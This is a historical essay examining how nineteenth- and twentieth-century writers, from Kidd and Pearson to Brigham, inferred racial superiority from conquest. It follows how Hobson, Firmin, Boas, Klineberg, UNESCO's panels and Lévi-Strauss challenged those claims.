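Seeley did not extend his scepticism about race beyond India. He compared the peoples of the Americas facing Europeans to sheep facing wolves, and placed Aboriginal Australians so low on the "ethnological scale" that they could never give trouble. He classed many of India's darker-skinned peoples as barbarous. Parry finds it ironic that Seeley, who attacked racial boasts throughout his lectures, is now accused of racism for ignoring Indigenous people, but the accusation is fair. Seeley explained England's success relative to France and Spain by trade and by its freedom from wars on the European continent. But he did not ask who else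 had fought on the Spanish side against the Incas, although that question had transformed his account of India.

### Kidd replaces intellect with character

Benjamin Kidd, a London civil servant, proposed a general theory of European dominance that also did not depend on superior intellect. He titled the ninth chapter of *Social Evolution* (1894) "Human Evolution Is Not Primarily Intellectual". The book caused some stir, according to the *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*.

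Kidd began that chapter by worrying that other peoples could learn every European art and invention and turn them against Europe, and that Europeans would therefore lose their position in time if they ruled only because of their intellect. He needed an advantage that was harder to copy. He called it social efficiency, meaning the discipline and cohesion that, in his view, decided contests between peoples. Its ingredients were energy, honesty, humanity, persistence and devotion to duty.

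Kidd argued that a people acquires these qualities through religion. In his view, a society lasts longer if its members make sacrifices for generations not yet born, but reason gives no one a motive to do that, because a reasoning individual will want to make the most of one short life. Religion supplies the motive by appealing to an authority beyond reason. Kidd concluded that societies with a strong religion outlast the others, and that natural selection favours religious character first and intelligence only as far as the two go together. He believed that a clever people whose morals lag behind its intellect dies out.

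Kidd argued that intellect was not the deciding factor, using evidence that other imperialists preferred to ignore. Galton had compared the arithmetic of the Damara, a people of what is now Namibia, unfavourably with that of his dog. Kidd replied that a man who matches sticks of tobacco to his fingers performs the same mental operation as a European, but without the help of an inherited number system. Kidd also cited academic results. The Aboriginal school at Remahyack, in Victoria, had come top of all the colony's state schools for three years running, with full marks. Indian and Burmese students in England sometimes beat the best English students they competed with. Black children in American public elementary schools progressed as fast as white ones.

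Kidd used one school's results to refute the theory that a people's children could not learn. The results were enough for that, though they could not establish the people's average ability. The Māori were his most awkward case. New Zealand's registrar-general reported that they could hardly be considered a naturally inferior race mentally, yet their numbers had fallen from 80,000 to 40,000 in fifty years. Kidd took this as proof that intelligence had not saved them. He attributed the fall to contact with a people of higher social efficiency, and did not consider in that passage whether disease or the loss of land had contributed.

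Kidd made the same argument about two European peoples. He thought the French intellectually superior in some respects to the English and Germans. In 1789 France had 26.3 million people to Britain's 9.6 million, and 50 percent more revenue. For a century later, he counted 101 million English speakers, excluding subject peoples and black Americans, and barely 40 million French. By his account, the French had lost the contest for North America and India despite being the abler people, and were now failing to replace themselves because parents were choosing to have fewer children. Kidd regarded this choice as reason serving the individual at the expense of the race.

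### Why Kidd still believed in European rule

Kidd still ranked races, but by social efficiency, which he called the "one absolute test of superiority". He placed the English-speaking peoples first and argued that the peoples of the tropics had too little social efficiency to develop their own countries. He described South American republics sunk in debt and revolution, and Caribbean harbours falling into ruin since the end of slavery. He contrasted these with India, with its new railways and irrigation works, and Egypt, where public debt had risen from £3 million to £89 million in the thirteen years before the British took charge. Nine years of British control had raised the price of Egyptian bonds from 59 to 98.

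Kidd believed that Europeans could not settle in the tropics, so he proposed that they govern them from the temperate zone through a small staff of officials. He ruled out forced labour and said that Britain took no exclusive profit from India or Egypt. But he also wrote that civilisation would not let tropical peoples prevent the use of the resources around them.

Kidd's position became easier to defend when he stopped basing it on intelligence. A people who passed the examinations could claim to be ready for self-government, but Kidd could accept their marks and still refuse by saying they lacked character, which nobody examined. He also treated this deficiency as beyond training, describing the energy of northern peoples as part of a cosmic order "which we have no power to alter". He thus gave up the claim that the decisive advantage was intellectual but kept a belief in a racial difference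 that was nearly as permanent. His theory did not strictly require this permanence, since people can teach a religion to outsiders. *The Science of Power*, published in 1918 after his death, put far more weight on what societies teach their children than on biological inheritance.

In a May 1895 review in *Popular Science Monthly*, W. D. Le Sueur rejected as unsupported the claim that tropical peoples were socially immature, according to a catalogue note in MDAH's *Stone Collection*, a Mississippi archive. That November the economist John A. Hobson published a longer attack, *Mr. Kidd’s Social Evolution*, which denied that reason and religion conflict. He argued that a mother who makes sacrifices for her children is not acting against her reason, because their good has become part of her own. He also objected that Kidd measured progress by "square miles of territory, bales of cotton goods"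 and the number of English people alive. By that standard, any people that expands is superior. The standard also ignored the growth of Celtic populations in the United States, Canada and Australia.

### Pearson's struggle of nations

Karl Pearson, a London mathematician who had developed Galton's statistics, brought intelligence back into the argument. He lectured in Newcastle in November 1900, when the Boer War in South Africa had shaken British confidence, and published the lecture as *National Life from the Standpoint of Science*. Hobson (1902) quotes him in *Imperialism* as saying that high civilisation has only ever come from struggle between races and "the survival of the physically and mentally fitter race". Pearson doubted that the races he called lower could produce a higher type even if Europeans left them to fight among themselves.

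Pearson thought a nation had to stay efficient by fighting races he considered inferior and by competing with its equals for trade routes, raw materials and food. Within the nation, he wanted to limit competition. He was a socialist, and thought that a people whose members fought each other for a living would be too divided to compete abroad. Limiting this competition would protect weak individuals whom hunger and disease would once have killed, so he also wanted society to control who had children.

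Pearson's argument is fully developed social Darwinism, and it infers mental fitness from conquest. If struggle selects the mentally fitter race, then the race that has won is the mentally fitter one. Pearson gives no other measure of mental fitness in the quoted words.

### Hobson's reply

Hobson had reported from South Africa before the Boer War and believed that empire served a small class of investors at the nation's expense. In the chapter "The Scientific Defence of Imperialism" he turned from the investors to the arguments of Pearson, Kidd and their allies, which he opposed. He summarised their case in three claims: progress requires the weaker races to go under, the "socially efficient" races survive, and we are the socially efficient race.

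He first criticized the phrase "socially efficient." It suggests a list of virtues, but in an argument about natural selection it can only mean able to beat other races, so saying that the efficient prevailed amounts to saying that the winners won. This criticism applies fully to Pearson. It is slightly unfair to Kidd, who named qualities, such as honesty and persistence, that someone could look for without knowing who had won. But Kidd never measured them, and in practice he inferred them from the size of the British empire.

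Imperial writers also made the mistake of inferring what ought to happen from what had happened. Stronger peoples have often destroyed weaker ones, and a biologist may record that fact. Hobson complained that imperialists treated this destruction as a necessity, then as a benefit, and finally as a duty. Even Pearson, who claimed to speak only as a scientist, wrote of "our right" to work the unused resources of Africa and Asia.

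The French writer Edmond Demolins argued instead that superiority in domestic life eventually brings political supremacy. He called this law as certain as gravitation and said that it explained and justified all European colonisation. Hobson noticed that English, French, German, Russian and American patriots were all sure of their own country's superiority and mission. Pearson could welcome this, since rival convictions make for a harder struggle. But it also makes a nation's confidence in its own superiority poor evidence of it.

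Hobson's strongest objection used Pearson's socialism against him. Pearson agreed that tribes gain when their members stop fighting each other, and that nations gain when their tribes do the same. Hobson asked why the process should stop at the nation. Pearson could have answered that peace within a group helps it because the group has rivals, and mankind as a whole has none. Hobson argued that competition continues after fighting ends. People who no longer struggle for food compete for wealth, honour, knowledge and skill, and he expected nations to do the same. He proposed a federation that would begin with the most similar European states and then expand.

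Some philosophers thought people of different nations lacked the shared experience that a political community needs. Hobson thought this was changing quickly. He argued that city-dwellers across Europe now had more in common in their reading, work and schooling than people in distant parts of a single nation had a century before.

Hobson also addressed an argument unrelated to racial merit. An American writer had claimed that growing populations must always outrun their food supply, so hunger drives nations to conquest. Hobson replied that humans, unlike animals, can raise their food supply through better farming and choose to have smaller families, so a law drawn from animals does not bind them.

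Hobson nevertheless left much of the racial theory unchallenged. He granted, for the sake of argument, that race struggle had produced civilisation, and disputed only whether it had to continue. He shared Pearson's wish to stop people of "bad stock" from having children. He objected to conquest as a method of selection, but did not address whether races differed in inborn ability.

### Adwa and Tsushima

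During this dispute, the results of two wars challenged those who took victory as proof of European racial superiority. On 1 March 1896, at Adwa in northern Ethiopia, the emperor Menelik II destroyed an Italian-led army that had advanced in separate columns over ground it had mapped badly. Menelik had perhaps 100,000 men, most of them with rifles. The Italian government fell within days, and in October Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence.

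Europeans mostly blamed the Italians for their defeat at Adwa, citing the general, Oreste Baratieri, the politicians who had pressed him to attack, and the faulty maps. These explanations are sensible, but hardly anyone who used race to explain European victories had looked so carefully for the mistakes of defeated Africans. Other Europeans reclassified the Ethiopians. Harold Marcus's 1971 article *The Black Men Who Turned White* describes how European writers who had despised the Ethiopians began to stress their Christianity, their Semitic language and their supposedly Caucasian descent. Moving a people into the winning race after it wins makes the theory impossible to refute. Adwa was also a problem for Kidd because it lies well inside the tropics, though it is nearly 2,000 metres high, so a believer in bracing climates could treat it as an exception, as Wallace had treated Mexico and Peru.

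Black writers abroad drew the opposite lesson from the battle. African American newspapers celebrated it, and the Haitian Benito Sylvain travelled to Ethiopia in 1897 to meet Menelik.

Japan's defeat of Russia in 1904–05 was harder to explain away, because the fighting lasted more than a year and involved some of the largest armies yet assembled. In May 1905 the Japanese navy sank or captured most of a Russian fleet at Tsushima. Alfred Zimmern, who was teaching Greek history at Oxford, put his lesson aside to tell the class about the victory of a non-white people over a white one, which he considered the most important event of their lifetimes. Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister, remembered waiting for the news as a boy. In America, W. E. B. Du Bois wrote that the spell of the word "white" was broken.

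Japan had bought its best battleships from British yards and borrowed much of the money for the war in London and New York. Its officers had studied European methods for a generation. One would expect this from Seeley's view of military discipline, and Kidd had feared it when he wrote that other peoples could take up Western inventions. But Kidd's followers could adapt their argument fairly easily. In 1906 the journalist Alfred Stead published *Great Japan: A Study of National Efficiency*, with a foreword by the former prime minister Lord Rosebery, and held the Japanese up as a model for the British.

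Neither war shows that the victors were born more intelligent. Ethiopia's numbers and rifles, along with Italian blunders, largely explain Adwa, and Russia had to supply its army against Japan along a single railway across Siberia. Anyone who accepts such explanations for African and Asian victories must also consider them for European victories.

### Grant and Stoddard fear defeat

In *The Passing of the Great Race* (1916), the American lawyer and conservationist Madison Grant limited the superior race to one group of Europeans. He divided Europeans into Nordics, Alpines and Mediterraneans, and credited conquest and government to the tall, fair Nordics of the north. Spain and Portugal had built the first overseas empires, so Grant claimed that the conquistadors had also been Nordic and that their stock had since died out in the Americas. He inferred their race largely from their achievements,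 as Gobineau had done to identify Aryan blood.

Grant thought the Mediterranean race was probably superior to the Nordics in intellectual attainments overall and certainly in art, though Nordics did better in science and literature. He credited Nordics with a distinctive talent for fighting, exploring and ruling. Even so, he expected them to lose, because they died in wars that others survived and, in American cities, were giving way to immigrants with larger families. In his account the ablest race was in danger of defeat, so success was no longer a reliable sign of superiority. The anthropologist Franz Boas attacked Grant's book in a review.

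Lothrop Stoddard, a historian trained at Harvard, extended the same fear beyond Europe in *The Rising Tide of Color Against White World-Supremacy* (1920), for which Grant wrote the introduction. Stoddard saw Japan's victory as the moment belief in white invincibility collapsed, and the First World War as a civil war among whites. He drew on Charles Pearson, a former Australian politician and no relation to Karl. Charles Pearson had predicted in 1893 that black and Asian nations would one day crowd Europeans out of much of the world, a forecast Kidd had rejected.

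Kidd had thought that the outcome would depend on events among Europeans, not in the part of the world Charles Pearson was watching. Stoddard thought those events had been a disaster. He accepted that Asians could master Western industry and weapons, and advised white governments to give up hope of ruling Asia for ever. In return, he wanted Asians to keep out of white countries, Africa and Latin America. He still believed in inborn racial differences and ranked Africans lowest. But he no longer treated white rule as the natural result of white superiority, and he called for immigration laws and controls on breeding to protect that rule. In 1924 the United States sharply cut immigration from southern and eastern Europe and barred most Asians.

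### Machines as a measure of peoples

Most Europeans who dealt with colonised peoples did not write theories as these men did. In *Machines as the Measure of Men* (1989), the historian Michael Adas studied British and French writing by travellers, missionaries and officials as well as social theorists. He found that early travellers had judged other peoples largely by religion. From the eighteenth century, and especially after Europe industrialised, writers increasingly judged them by their science and technology, such as whether they had steam engines, accurate clocks or a knowledge of astronomy. Adas concluded that this standard often mattered more than any biological theory of race.

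The clergyman Farrar used machines as evidence for a racial theory, but the same evidence could be read differently. An official might arrogantly rank Indians below Europeans because they had no railways, yet deny that the difference was inborn. He might expect Indian engineers to run railways within a generation and support schools to train them. Adas found that many Europeans believed non-Europeans could learn, although racial theories made some of them doubtful, particularly about Africans.

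The strictly racial theory was therefore probably less common than the belief in European superiority. The near-unanimity that Cave describes is consistent with this, because many people could say that Europeans knew more or reasoned better without claiming that the difference was inborn. It is impossible to count how many people held each view, since a writer could attribute the difference to education on one page and ancestry on the next. Adas ends with the First World War, when Europeans killed one another by the million with their most advanced machines, and many writers in Europe and Asia stopped accepting machinery as proof of a higher civilisation.

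## Scholars reject inborn racial ranking, 1885–1952

Grant and Stoddard feared that white rule was ending, but they never doubted that races differed in inborn ability. Few critics of empire doubted it either. The scholars who did disputed the last two steps of the argument from conquest, namely that the victors' advantage was general mental ability and that they had inherited it.

### Firmin and the Paris anthropologists

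Anténor Firmin, a lawyer and former school inspector from northern Haiti, was in Paris as a diplomat when the city's Anthropological Society elected him a member in July 1884. The surgeon Paul Broca had founded the society in 1859. According to Science News' *Anténor Firmin challenged anthropology's racist roots 150 years ago*, Broca believed that skull measurements could identify human populations, which anthropologists could then rank. Firmin wondered how men could be equal members of a society that considered them unequal on scientific grounds. He thought of asking for a debate but expected his colleagues to treat him as an intruder, so he wrote a book of more than 650 pages. Its title, *De l'égalité des races humaines* (1885), or *The Equality of the Human Races*, reverses Gobineau's.

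Firmin relied on published tables rather than his own measurements. He took most of them from a textbook by Broca's successor Paul Topinard and checked whether they supported the ranking that anthropologists drew from them. Broca's figures for the capacity of men's skulls seemed to support it, ranging from 1,558 cubic centimetres for modern Parisians to 1,518 for Chinese and 1,430 for West Africans. But Broca had admitted that two people measuring the same skull could differ by more than 50 cubic centimetres, and that one person's repeated measurements of it could vary by almost as much.

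Random errors of that size mostly cancel out in an average of 85 skulls, so they cannot explain the whole gap between Parisians and West Africans. Comparisons between collections are less reliable, because one measurer's habit of packing the filling tightly does not cancel out. The ranking also changed with the measurer. Barnard Davis, an Englishman who filled skulls with sand, found averages of 1,452 for Chinese and for Dahomeans from West Africa, and 1,412 for Anglo-Saxons. Firmin suspected that Broca had steered his results towards a hierarchy, but the only evidence he gave was how neatly they fitted it.

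His better argument was that the other measurements did not put the world's peoples in roughly the same order, though they should have if each reflected inborn intelligence.

| Measurement | Averages that Firmin cited, highest first |
|---|---|
| Facial angle, the slope of the face from forehead to jaw | Breton-speaking Bretons 76.8°, Africans 74.8°, French-speaking Bretons 74.4°, Chinese 72.4° |
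| Narrowest breadth of the forehead | Sami 100.0 mm, Parisians 95.7, Africans 94.2, Australians 92.7, Chinese 92.5 |
| Volume of the braincase relative to the eye sockets | New Zealanders 32.5, Italians 27.7, Africans 27.2, Australians 25.6 |

Some of these samples were tiny, with three New Zealanders and two Australians in the last row. Broca had conceded that a two-degree difference in facial angle was smaller than the error caused by the varying shape of a small bone at the base of the nose. He had also written that only a few bodily traits could establish a race's superiority, but Firmin looked for such traits and concluded that there were none.

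Firmin sometimes relaxed this standard when a measurement favoured Africans. A German anatomist had proposed passing the measuring tape over the bulges of the forehead, which increased the head measurements of 25 Africans by 18 millimetres and reduced those of 25 men from the Auvergne by three. Firmin welcomed the result and wrote that such bulges usually indicated great intellectual gifts. But he added that gifts come to nothing without instruction, and that nobody could fairly compare the races until black people had schools. The same objection applies to everything Galton had inferred from the careers of black Americans.

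### Haiti as a counterexample

Firmin also used the history of his own country, Haiti, as evidence. In 1791 enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose against their owners. They and their allies later defeated the army that Napoleon sent to recover the colony, and in 1804 they declared the independence of Haiti. Firmin repeated the French abolitionist Victor Schoelcher's account of the battle of Vertières in November 1803, in which the Haitian officer François Capois led charge after charge against a French fort. A cannonball killed his horse and another shot carried off his hat. The French commander, Rochambeau, halted the firing and sent a rider to convey his army's admiration, and then the battle resumed.

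Galton had treated Toussaint Louverture as the upper limit of black ability. Firmin thought Toussaint's life showed how much ability slavery had hidden. He wrote that Toussaint was over twenty when an old man named Baptiste taught him the alphabet, and about fifty when he joined the rebels, at first as a doctor. Firmin also described what the Haitians did after the war, when many Europeans expected former slaves to be incapable of governing themselves. In 1814, French agents offered the rulers of Haiti's two states money and high military rank to return the country to France, and both refused. One of them, Alexandre Pétion, later supplied Simón Bolívar with men, arms and money for his campaign against Spanish rule in South America.

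If victory is proof of inborn intelligence, then the Haitians proved theirs by defeating the French. Knox blamed the climate for the French defeat, and a British blockade also weakened the French by cutting off their supplies. But anyone who makes allowances for such disadvantages must also make them for the Aztecs.

Firmin sometimes went beyond arguing for equality. He called Toussaint the clearest proof of the black race's "native superiority", which repeats his opponents' mistake of ranking races by inborn ability and contradicts the title of his book. A few brilliant generals cannot show whether a population's average ability is high or low. The Haitian Revolution did, however, refute the claim that black people could not organise an army, beat a European one, or run a state without white direction. Firmin's argument that ancient Egypt was a black civilisation and taught the Greeks is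 much more doubtful. Theories of Race's *Anténor Firmin* calls it a minority position even now.

Firmin gave the society a signed copy of the book. Fluehr-Lobban, in *Anténor Firmin and Haiti's contribution to anthropology*, found that the society's journal noted the gift but never reviewed the book. The society's records show that he spoke only twice. On one occasion Clémence Royer, who had translated Darwin's *Origin of Species* into French, asked whether he owed his intellect and his place in the society to some white ancestor. A few years later, European writers similarly credited the Ethiopian victory at Adwa to white ancestry. The book soon went out of print, and nobody reissued it in Haiti until 1968 or published an English translation until 2000, so it had little effect on the argument in Europe or the United States.

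### Boas separates achievement from aptitude

Franz Boas, a German-born anthropologist who had trained in physics and lived among the Inuit of Baffin Island, reached a far larger audience. In August 1894 he addressed the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Brooklyn on *Human faculty as determined by race*. He later revised and enlarged the address for his lectures in Boston and Mexico City, which became *The mind of primitive man* (1911). Quotations here are from the book.

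Boas began by explaining that Europeans inferred their higher aptitude for civilisation from their higher civilisation, and then took every bodily difference from the white race as a mark of inferiority. This reasoning rested on the rarely stated assumption that achievement comes solely or mainly from aptitude. Boas also gave the best reply open to its defenders, that even if achievement is an imperfect measure, the race that got furthest is probably the most gifted if all races have had the same chances.

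He answered that they had not had the same chances. In the ancient Near East, civilisation passed from one people to another. The more civilised side often lost its wars, and the conquerors then learned from the people they had beaten. No single people had made these civilisations, because inventions crossed every boundary of race and language.

Boas judged the civilisations of ancient Peru and Central America to be nearly equal to those of the ancient Old World, which had reached the same stage three or four thousand years earlier. Geologists of his day put the age of humanity at more than 100,000 years, so he questioned the significance of one branch of mankind reaching that stage after 100,000 years and another after 104,000. He pointed out that two infants a few months old are much alike, whereas one old man may be vigorous and another of the same age in decline. Similarly, he argued,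 two peoples who develop at varying speeds will come to differ by accident, and the difference will grow with time.

He did no calculation, but a simple one shows what he meant. Suppose that two peoples progress at the same average rate, and that the progress each makes in a century varies randomly, with a standard deviation of half the average. After 1,000 centuries, the gap between them will have a standard deviation of about 22 centuries. A gap of 3,000 years or more would then appear by chance nearly one time in five, and a gap of 4,000 years or more about one time in fourteen.

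The result depends on an invented figure for the variation and on the starting date. A delay of 4,000 years is much harder to dismiss if the count starts with the first farmers, around 10,000 years ago. Boas said he would change his mind if the same race were shown to have lagged repeatedly in independent cases, but nobody had such evidence, because there was only one Old World and one New World to compare. Chance is also a weak explanation, since it removes the need for a difference in aptitude without identifying what caused the delay.

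### Why Europeans met other peoples at a disadvantage

Boas argued that, for several reasons, the tribes of ancient Europe had met Mediterranean civilisation on easier terms than the peoples Europeans reached in his own day. He was answering a harder objection that he had raised against himself. The ancient tribes had taken up civilisation readily, while many peoples in his day dwindled when Europeans arrived, which might seem to prove that Europeans were better at learning.

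Differences in appearance were one obstacle to assimilation. A Gaul who learned Roman ways looked much like a Roman and could join Roman society. Europeans still saw an African or Native American who mastered European ways as a member of an inferior race. Boas thought this prejudice also held back black Americans, and he was surprised by how much they had achieved despite it.

Boas also pointed to disease. He wrote that epidemics had done less harm in ancient Europe because of "the permanent contiguity of the people of the Old World", who had always been exposed to the same influences, whereas the invasion of America and Polynesia brought new diseases. When many people die in a thinly settled area, he wrote, "the economic life, as well as the social structure, is almost completely destroyed". Darwin had found these deaths mysterious. Boas explained them by prior isolation, which has nothing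 to do with intelligence. However, he considered the epidemics too well known to describe and gave no figures. He was also explaining why societies fell apart under colonisation, not why they lost battles, and his point about thinly settled areas did not apply to central Mexico or the Andes.

The gap in manufacturing had also grown. Roman goods were handmade, like those of the tribes who bought them. In Boas's day, a hunter could earn a steel tool from a trader with one day's work. Making an equivalent himself would have taken weeks, so he stopped making his own. In North America and parts of Siberia, so many settlers arrived that the inhabitants had no time to adapt.

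Boas tested this account by looking for an African region where newcomers had behaved differently. In the Sudan, the belt of grassland south of the Sahara, Muslims from the north had married into local families and raised the children as their own, and large states such as Bornu had flourished. Europeans, by contrast, mostly sent goods and a few agents. Boas gave the newcomers too much credit, since archaeologists have found West African towns older than Islam. The comparison is still evidence against the claim that Africans could not sustain large states.

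Boas concluded that history had done far more than inborn ability to bring some races to civilisation. He argued that European expansion had cut short other peoples' development regardless of their ability, so theorists could not infer that ability from those peoples' position after conquest.

### Brains and the heads of immigrants

Boas knew that even if achievement was ruled out as evidence for ranking races, anatomy could still be cited. He found that no race was consistently the least apelike. Europeans had small faces, which were less apelike, but a great deal of body hair, which was more apelike. Africans' fuller lips and limb proportions were less apelike than those of Europeans.

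Boas conceded more about brains than Firmin had. He accepted that white men's brains were heavier on average than those of most other races, and thought it more than probable that a larger brain brought greater ability. But he considered the link among humans too loose to rank anyone. The French anthropologist Léonce Manouvrier had found that the skulls of 35 eminent men averaged 1,665 cubic centimetres and those of 45 murderers 1,580, compared with 1,560 for ordinary men. The ordinary skulls and brains in such studies often came from poor, badly fed people, and poor food reduces the size of the whole body, including the brain. Boas could also quote Karl Pearson, the advocate of racial struggle, who had compared head measurements with intelligence and found little relationship.

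Between 1908 and 1910, Boas's team measured nearly 18,000 immigrants and their children in New York to test whether head shape was fixed. Craniometrists had treated the cephalic index, the breadth of the head as a percentage of its length, as a permanent mark of race. Boas found that the American-born children of eastern European Jews had longer heads than their siblings born abroad, and that the American-born children of Sicilians had rounder ones. In 2002 Corey Sparks and Richard Jantz re-analysed the data and argued that these changes were small compared with the differences that remained between groups. Clarence Gravlee and colleagues replied in 2003 that Boas had claimed no more than the data supported. Both arguments can be right, because Boas needed only to show that the index could change in one generation. His study provided no direct evidence about mental ability.

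He argued that nobody had shown an inborn difference between races large enough to matter, and that the people asserting one had the burden of proof. He did not claim to have proved that races were equal. In the last chapter of the 1911 book, he allowed that black Americans might produce fewer great men than white Americans, but insisted that vast numbers of them would outdo their white competitors.

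### The Army tests

American psychologists thought they could now measure intelligence directly. In 1917 and 1918 a team led by Robert Yerkes tested about 1.75 million Army recruits. Men who could read English took a written test called Alpha, and the others took Beta, which used pictures. In one Alpha question, recruits had to choose whether Crisco was a medicine, a disinfectant, a toothpaste or a food. In a Beta question, they had to draw the missing net on a picture of a tennis court. Yerkes still maintained that the tests measured native ability.

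Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist who had worked on the Army programme, turned its results into a racial ranking in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923), for which Yerkes wrote the foreword. Brigham took the hereditarian view that average differences in intelligence between groups are largely genetic. Using Grant's three races, he estimated how much Nordic, Alpine and Mediterranean blood each European country contained, and concluded that Nordics were the most intelligent. He put black Americans last. *Inventing The SAT* (Owen, 1984) quotes his view that the United States faced a racial mixture "infinitely worse" than any European country's.

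In Brigham's data, immigrants who had lived in the United States for five years or less scored at a mental age of a little over eleven, while those who had been there for more than twenty years scored nearly fourteen, about the same as white men born in the country. The obvious explanation is that the longer-settled immigrants had learned English and become familiar with things like Crisco and tennis. Brigham instead concluded that each wave of immigrants had been less intelligent than the last. Boas attacked this conclusion in the magazine *Current History*, as JTA's *Digest of Public Opinion on Jewish Matters* reported at the time.

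Alpha scores also rose with years of schooling, with a correlation of about 0.75, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Yerkes argued that intelligent people stay in school longer, which is partly true. But half the black recruits from the South had left school by the end of the third grade, in states that spent very little on schools for black children.

Scholars disagree about how much the tests influenced the immigration law of 1924, though Congress had enough reasons to restrict immigration without them. In a passage reprinted in New Learning Online's *Yerkes' Army Intelligence Tests*, Gould wrote that members of Congress frequently invoked the Army data. Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein searched the record in 1983 and found that intelligence tests hardly came up in the floor debates.

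### Bond and Klineberg compare regions

Horace Mann Bond, who directed education at Langston University in Oklahoma, reviewed Brigham's book in 1924. He warned that the tests had become "funds for propaganda and encouragement for prejudice", in a passage quoted in Facing History & Ourselves' *Challenging Racist Assumptions*, and he urged black students to learn every detail of how they worked. He did so himself, and that year he pointed out that black recruits from some northern states had outscored white recruits from some southern ones. The psychologist Otto Klineberg later made the comparison famous. These are median scores on Alpha:

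| White recruits | Median | Black recruits | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | 41.25 | Ohio | 49.50 |
| Kentucky | 41.50 | Illinois | 47.35 |
| Arkansas | 41.55 | New York | 45.02 |

Bond attributed the difference to schools. If Alpha measured inborn racial ability, hereditarians had to explain why white people in Mississippi had less of it than black people in Ohio. The hereditarian psychologist Henry Garrett objected that the comparison used the highest black scores and the lowest white ones, and that white recruits still scored higher than black recruits from the same state. Other hereditarians suggested that the most intelligent black southerners had moved north.

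Klineberg tested the second answer. In *Negro Intelligence and Selective Migration* (1935), he looked up the school records of black children who had left several southern cities and found that their marks had been about average. He also gave intelligence tests to southern-born black children in New York. In one group, those who had lived in the city for less than a year had an average IQ of about 81, while those who had lived there for more than four years averaged about 87, the same as black children born there. He was comparing different children, so the earlier arrivals might have been abler from the start. Everett Lee removed that doubt in 1951 by following the same children through the Philadelphia schools and finding that their scores also rose.

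Klineberg had earlier examined why some groups did badly on timed tests. For *An Experimental Study of Speed and Other Factors in "Racial" Differences* (1928), he tested Yakama children in Washington State and black children in New York and rural West Virginia, among others. The Yakama children worked more slowly than white children but made fewer mistakes, and telling them to hurry made little difference. Black children in New York worked faster than those in West Virginia. Klineberg concluded that speed was largely a habit that children picked up from the people around them. The Army tests had strict time limits, which favored people who had learned to work quickly.

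By 1930, six years after the immigration law had passed, Brigham had come to agree with much of this. In an article in *Psychological Review* that year, he wrote that "one of the most pretentious of these comparative racial studies", his own book, was "without foundation". He now held that the tests were unsuitable for comparing people who had grown up with different languages, and that he should never have combined Alpha and Beta into a single scale, because they measured different things.

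The regional results show that surroundings can change average scores by as much as the supposed racial differences, so the raw gap is not reliable evidence about inheritance, though the results do not prove that inheritance contributed nothing. Garrett was right that a gap remained within each state, but black and white children in the same state did not have the same schools, incomes or medical care, so that gap does not prove an inherited difference. Separating the two influences would have required groups that differed only in ancestry, and the United States had none in 1918. Tests of American recruits also could not show how intelligent Aztecs and Spaniards had been in 1519.

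### UNESCO's two statements

By the 1940s most American psychologists had stopped treating racial averages as inborn, and Nazi Germany had made racial science disreputable. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, wanted to give this change scientific backing. In December 1949 it brought together eight scholars in Paris, most of them sociologists or social anthropologists. Ashley Montagu, a British-American anthropologist who had studied under Boas, drafted much of their statement, and UNESCO published it in July 1950.

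The panel declared that all humans belong to one species, and that for practical purposes race was less a biological fact than a "social myth". They recommended speaking of ethnic groups instead. On intelligence, they wrote that groups with similar cultural opportunities have about the same average achievement. They ended by claiming that biology supported an ethic of universal brotherhood, because humans are born with drives towards co-operation.

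Geneticists and physical anthropologists, including several who detested racism, complained that a panel with few biologists had spoken for biology. Some thought it absurd to call race a myth when populations plainly differed in inherited traits. Others pointed out that no two large groups had ever had equal opportunities, so the panel could not know that their achievements would be equal if they did. The remark about brotherhood also embarrassed them, since people can owe one another decent treatment whatever biologists discover about their drives.

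UNESCO convened a second panel in June 1951, this time mainly of geneticists and physical anthropologists. In its statement, the panel kept race as a biological term for populations that differ in the frequency of some genes. It found no basis in existing knowledge for believing that groups differ in their innate capacity for intellectual and emotional development. The panel considered it "possible, though not proved" that some innate capacities were more common in one group than in another, but certain that these capacities varied at least as much within a group as between groups.

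UNESCO sent this text to about a hundred other specialists and published their objections in 1952. The British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher rejected its central claim because he believed that science gave a firm basis for thinking that groups differed in innate intellectual and emotional capacity. The American geneticist Hermann Muller, a strong opponent of racism, objected more narrowly that since populations differ in the genes that influence bodies, it would be a strange coincidence if they were exactly equal in the genes that influence minds. But he expected the average differences to be small compared with those between individuals and with the effects of upbringing. Fritz Lenz, who had helped to build the racial science of Nazi Germany, also objected.

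Muller's argument is sound as far as it goes, but it gives no basis for ranking races. It predicts that some difference exists, but not its size or direction, so it cannot explain why Spain conquered Mexico. The 1951 panel had given up the claim that equality was proved, which it could not support, but kept the supportable claim that inferiority was unproved.

### Lévi-Strauss on exchange between cultures

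The French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss had sat on the first panel, and he saw that neither statement would satisfy an ordinary reader. In *Race and History*, a short book he wrote for UNESCO in 1952, he imagined the reader asking why, if the races have equal abilities, white people's civilisation had made such enormous progress while others fell behind. If anthropologists denied racial inequality without answering that question, he argued, the old explanation would return.

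His first reply was that progress depends partly on who is judging. A passenger on a moving train can study another train travelling alongside, but sees one going the opposite way only as a blur. Similarly, we notice change in societies that are heading where ours is heading, and tend to call the others stationary. The West would rank first by the energy available to each person, but the Inuit and the Bedouin would rank first by skill at living in harsh country.

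This leaves the question open, because guns and engines gave Europeans real power over people who measured progress differently. Lévi-Strauss acknowledged that power, writing that other peoples had adopted Western ways less by free choice than because Europeans had arrived with soldiers, trading posts and plantations and left them little alternative. He also accepted that some societies had accumulated inventions much faster than others, and set out to explain how.

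He compared inventors to gamblers at roulette who are hoping for a long run of numbers. A gambler who plays alone may wait all his life for the run, but several who bet at different tables and pool their winning numbers will complete it much sooner. If an isolated culture has a one-in-100 chance in each generation of making the next useful invention, it will need 300 generations, on average, to make three. Ten cultures that share every discovery will need about 31, even though their people are no cleverer and each culture has the same one-in-100 chance.

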